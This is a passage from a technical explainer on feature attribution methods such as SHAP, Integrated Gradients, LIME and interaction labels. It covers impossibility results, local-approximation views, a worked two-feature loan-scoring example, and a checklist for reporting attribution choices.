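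- The scores satisfy completeness, and in a model without interactions each feature gets the score it would get as the only feature. Integrated Gradients meets this condition, as does SHAP, which here means the Shapley value with absent features averaged over data.
- At least some of the baseline values lie outside the interval around the input that the question concerns.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in either of the two ways in question inside the interval and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this.

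In the worst case, any test that uses only the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has does no better than a coin flip. Its chance of recognising the first behaviour and its chance of recognising the second then add up to at most 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and we want to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases from 1.5 to 2.5. One model outputs x − 2 in this interval, and another outputs 2 − x. We extend each with a straight line from its value at 1.5 to an output of 0 at the baseline. Both models then output 0 at both the baseline and the input, so by completeness the feature scores 0 in both. If we draw the lines to −5 at the baseline instead, the feature scores 5 in both. To include more features, we can add any function of each additional feature without changing the first feature's score.

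Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem only for single features, but it also applies to interaction scores. The models in their proof are sums of single-feature functions. In such models, every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the null feature axiom gives groups of two or more features a score of zero. Even the full list of synergies at the input is therefore the same for the rising and the falling model. The synergy functions differ between the two models, but evaluating them near the input requires running the model there.

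The theorem limits what one can infer from the scores of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which both satisfy the properties it assumes. Sarpong and Commey are therefore inaccurate when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties.

It is also a worst-case result, and real models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examine an average case, the models axⁿ − x at the input 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models if the baseline values average 0 and their nth powers average between ½ and 1. (The printed statement omits the condition that the values average 0, but the proof needs it.) This share depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline of 0.8 and n = 2, it is only about 2%.

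Their experiments used ten neural networks for each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. Each test changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the methods' scores predicted the direction of the output's response, or whether the response was unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tables, some simpler methods were often much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to perturbed copies). On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

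For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and we want to detect any change of 0.1 or more as the feature varies over a range of length 1. If there is such a change, the output differs from its starting value on at least a tenth of the range. A random query therefore detects it with a probability of at least 10%, and 44 random queries detect it with a probability of at least 99%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that takes about 20,000 queries.

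Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about the whole model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. The gradient of a linear model reveals all its coefficients. If the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, its gradient at one point is no longer informative. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. An explanation can fail this demanding standard and still answer a narrow question, such as what the output would be at the baseline.

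### Explanations as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) argues that explanation methods disagree because they describe different regions of the model. It shows that eight common methods all approximate the model with a linear one, but differ in where and how they measure the error. The gradient and SmoothGrad use points around the input, Integrated Gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, and LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion use masked inputs.

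A "no free lunch" theorem shows that if an explanation is accurate in one region, its error in some other region is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear model. So no explanation is best everywhere unless the model is itself linear. Faith-Shap extends this linear approximation by adding terms for groups of features.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by whether it recovers the coefficients of a linear model. For continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad meet this criterion. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the mask-based methods instead return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Masks can also miss what happens between the baseline and the input, so Han and colleagues recommend mask-based methods only for on/off features. For features with several discrete values, they recommend designing a new method.

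Their criterion favours one goal over another. If a feature has the coefficient 0.1 and the value 100, the output changes by 0.1 for each unit of change in the feature, but the feature contributes 10 to the difference from a baseline of zero, and 10 is the number needed to divide that difference among the features.

In an experiment on life-expectancy data, the best method again depended on the goal, in this case the type of perturbation used in the test. Han and colleagues perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed, with smaller changes scoring better. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the features were replaced with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added.

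Bilodeau and colleagues reply that the problem is worse than the "no free lunch" theorem suggests, because complete and linear attributions can fail even in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. The two results are compatible because Integrated Gradients approximates the model along the line from the baseline to the input, so its scores need not describe a small interval around the input.

### Substitution or switching off?

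A negative interaction can mean that two features do the same job, or that one switches the other off. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, separates the two cases. For each feature, the method computes three effects, averaged over background rows from the training data:

- the feature's effect alone, when the other features come from the background row,
- its effect in context, when the other features have their input values,
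- the effect of switching all the other features to their input values while this one stays at its background value.

The first two are the pure and full effects under marginal removal, and the interaction is the full effect minus the pure effect. The table gives the results for feature 1 of two logical functions when all four combinations of values are equally likely in the background.

| | x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1) | x₁ AND x₂ at (1, 0) |
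|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect in context | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the other feature | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Label | redundant | gated |

In the OR function, feature 2 already produces the output of 1, so it substitutes for feature 1. In the AND function, feature 2 is off and blocks feature 1. The interaction is the same in both, and only the effect of feature 2 differs.

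Each feature gets one of six labels. It is *inactive* if both of its own effects are negligible, *standalone* if they are about equal, *reversed* if they have opposite signs, and *amplified* if the effect in context is larger. If the context weakens the effect, the feature is *redundant* when the other features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and *gated* otherwise. The labels depend on the threshold for a negligible effect, which is by default a tenth of the output's standard deviation over the background.

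In tests on known functions, interaction values alone never separated substitution from gating, while the labels identified the two correctly in about 75% of cases. On real data, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. The method is slightly worse than dedicated indices at finding interacting pairs, so it is better suited to describing interactions than to searching for them. Oh obtained similar results by applying the labels to Shapley interaction values, combined with the attributions of the other features.

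In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single score for smoking would not show this.

### A loan application with two correlated features

Suppose a lender computes a risk score from an applicant's debt x₁ and credit-card use x₂:

F = 2x₁ + x₁x₂.

The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 scores 4, which is high enough for a rejection.

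The applicant asks which entry made the score higher than an average applicant's. This calls for a baseline of (0, 0) and, with only two features, the synergy function. An auditor asks which of the two records would have pointed to this score if the lender had seen only that one. The answer depends on what the lender could infer from each record, so this calls for conditional removal and each feature's effect alone. The table gives the terms for both, with marginal removal for comparison. The terms follow from the formulas of Fumagalli and colleagues for a model of this kind.

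| Removal | Output with both features absent | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | −2 |

Debt matters more than card use for the applicant. It adds 2 by itself and another 2 in combination with card use, which has no effect alone. Replacing debt with its average lowers the score from 4 to 0, while replacing card use lowers it only to 2.

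The auditor's answer is card use. Someone who knows only that x₁ = 1 expects a score of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, but someone who knows only that x₂ = 2 expects 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, the actual score. High card use suggests high debt, and the model responds strongly to debt.

The interaction is 2 for the applicant because the model multiplies the features, but −2 for the auditor because the records contain overlapping information. For a correlation of ρ, the conditional interaction is 2 − 8ρ, which is negative when ρ exceeds 0.25. The ranking by Shapley value also reverses. Debt gets 3 and card use gets 1 with the baseline, but debt gets 1 and card use gets 2.5 with conditional removal.

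The lender might instead ask which record to request first from all future applicants. This question concerns the model's general behaviour, and the answer is again debt. The score has a variance of 5.25. The expected score given debt alone has a variance of 4.5, compared with 1.5 given card use alone.

If the applicant wants to know what a small change would do, the lender should run the model on the changed inputs. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.8 reduces the score to 3.2, and lowering x₂ from 2 to 1.8 reduces it to 3.8. Paying off a credit card might lower both, which would reduce the score to 3.04. Whether paying off the card would lower both inputs is a causal question about the applicant's finances, and the lender can't answer it from the formula or any attribution.

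Oh's labels also need careful interpretation here, because they can depend on correlation in the data. Under marginal removal, card use has an effect of −0.5 alone and 2 in context, so its label is "reversed". The −0.5 comes entirely from the correlation. If the features were uncorrelated, the effect alone would be 0 and the label would be "amplified".

Correlation causes another problem when the lender retrains the model. Two models can be equally accurate while relying on debt and card use to different degrees, so the ranking of the features may change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete. Averaging the attributions over many models makes them more stable but no longer fully ranks the correlated features against each other.

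### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It asks them to state the choices that define the method:

| Choice | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent |
| Reference | what the method compares the input with |
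| Path | which points lie between reference and input |
| Perturbation distribution | which inputs count as nearby |
| Conservation rule | what quantity the method passes back through a network |

Not every method involves all five. For the applicant's explanation, the essential facts are that absent features take their average values and that the reference is (0, 0). The auditor's explanation also has to include which data were used to compute the conditional averages, because the correlation could be different in another group of applicants.

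A report of interaction scores should also state the largest group size and the rule for distributing synergies. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a score of 2 for a pair is the pair's own synergy or a share of a larger group's. The report should also state the output scale, since an interaction in a probability may disappear in the log-odds.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. For a decision tree, the maximum depth is especially useful to disclose.
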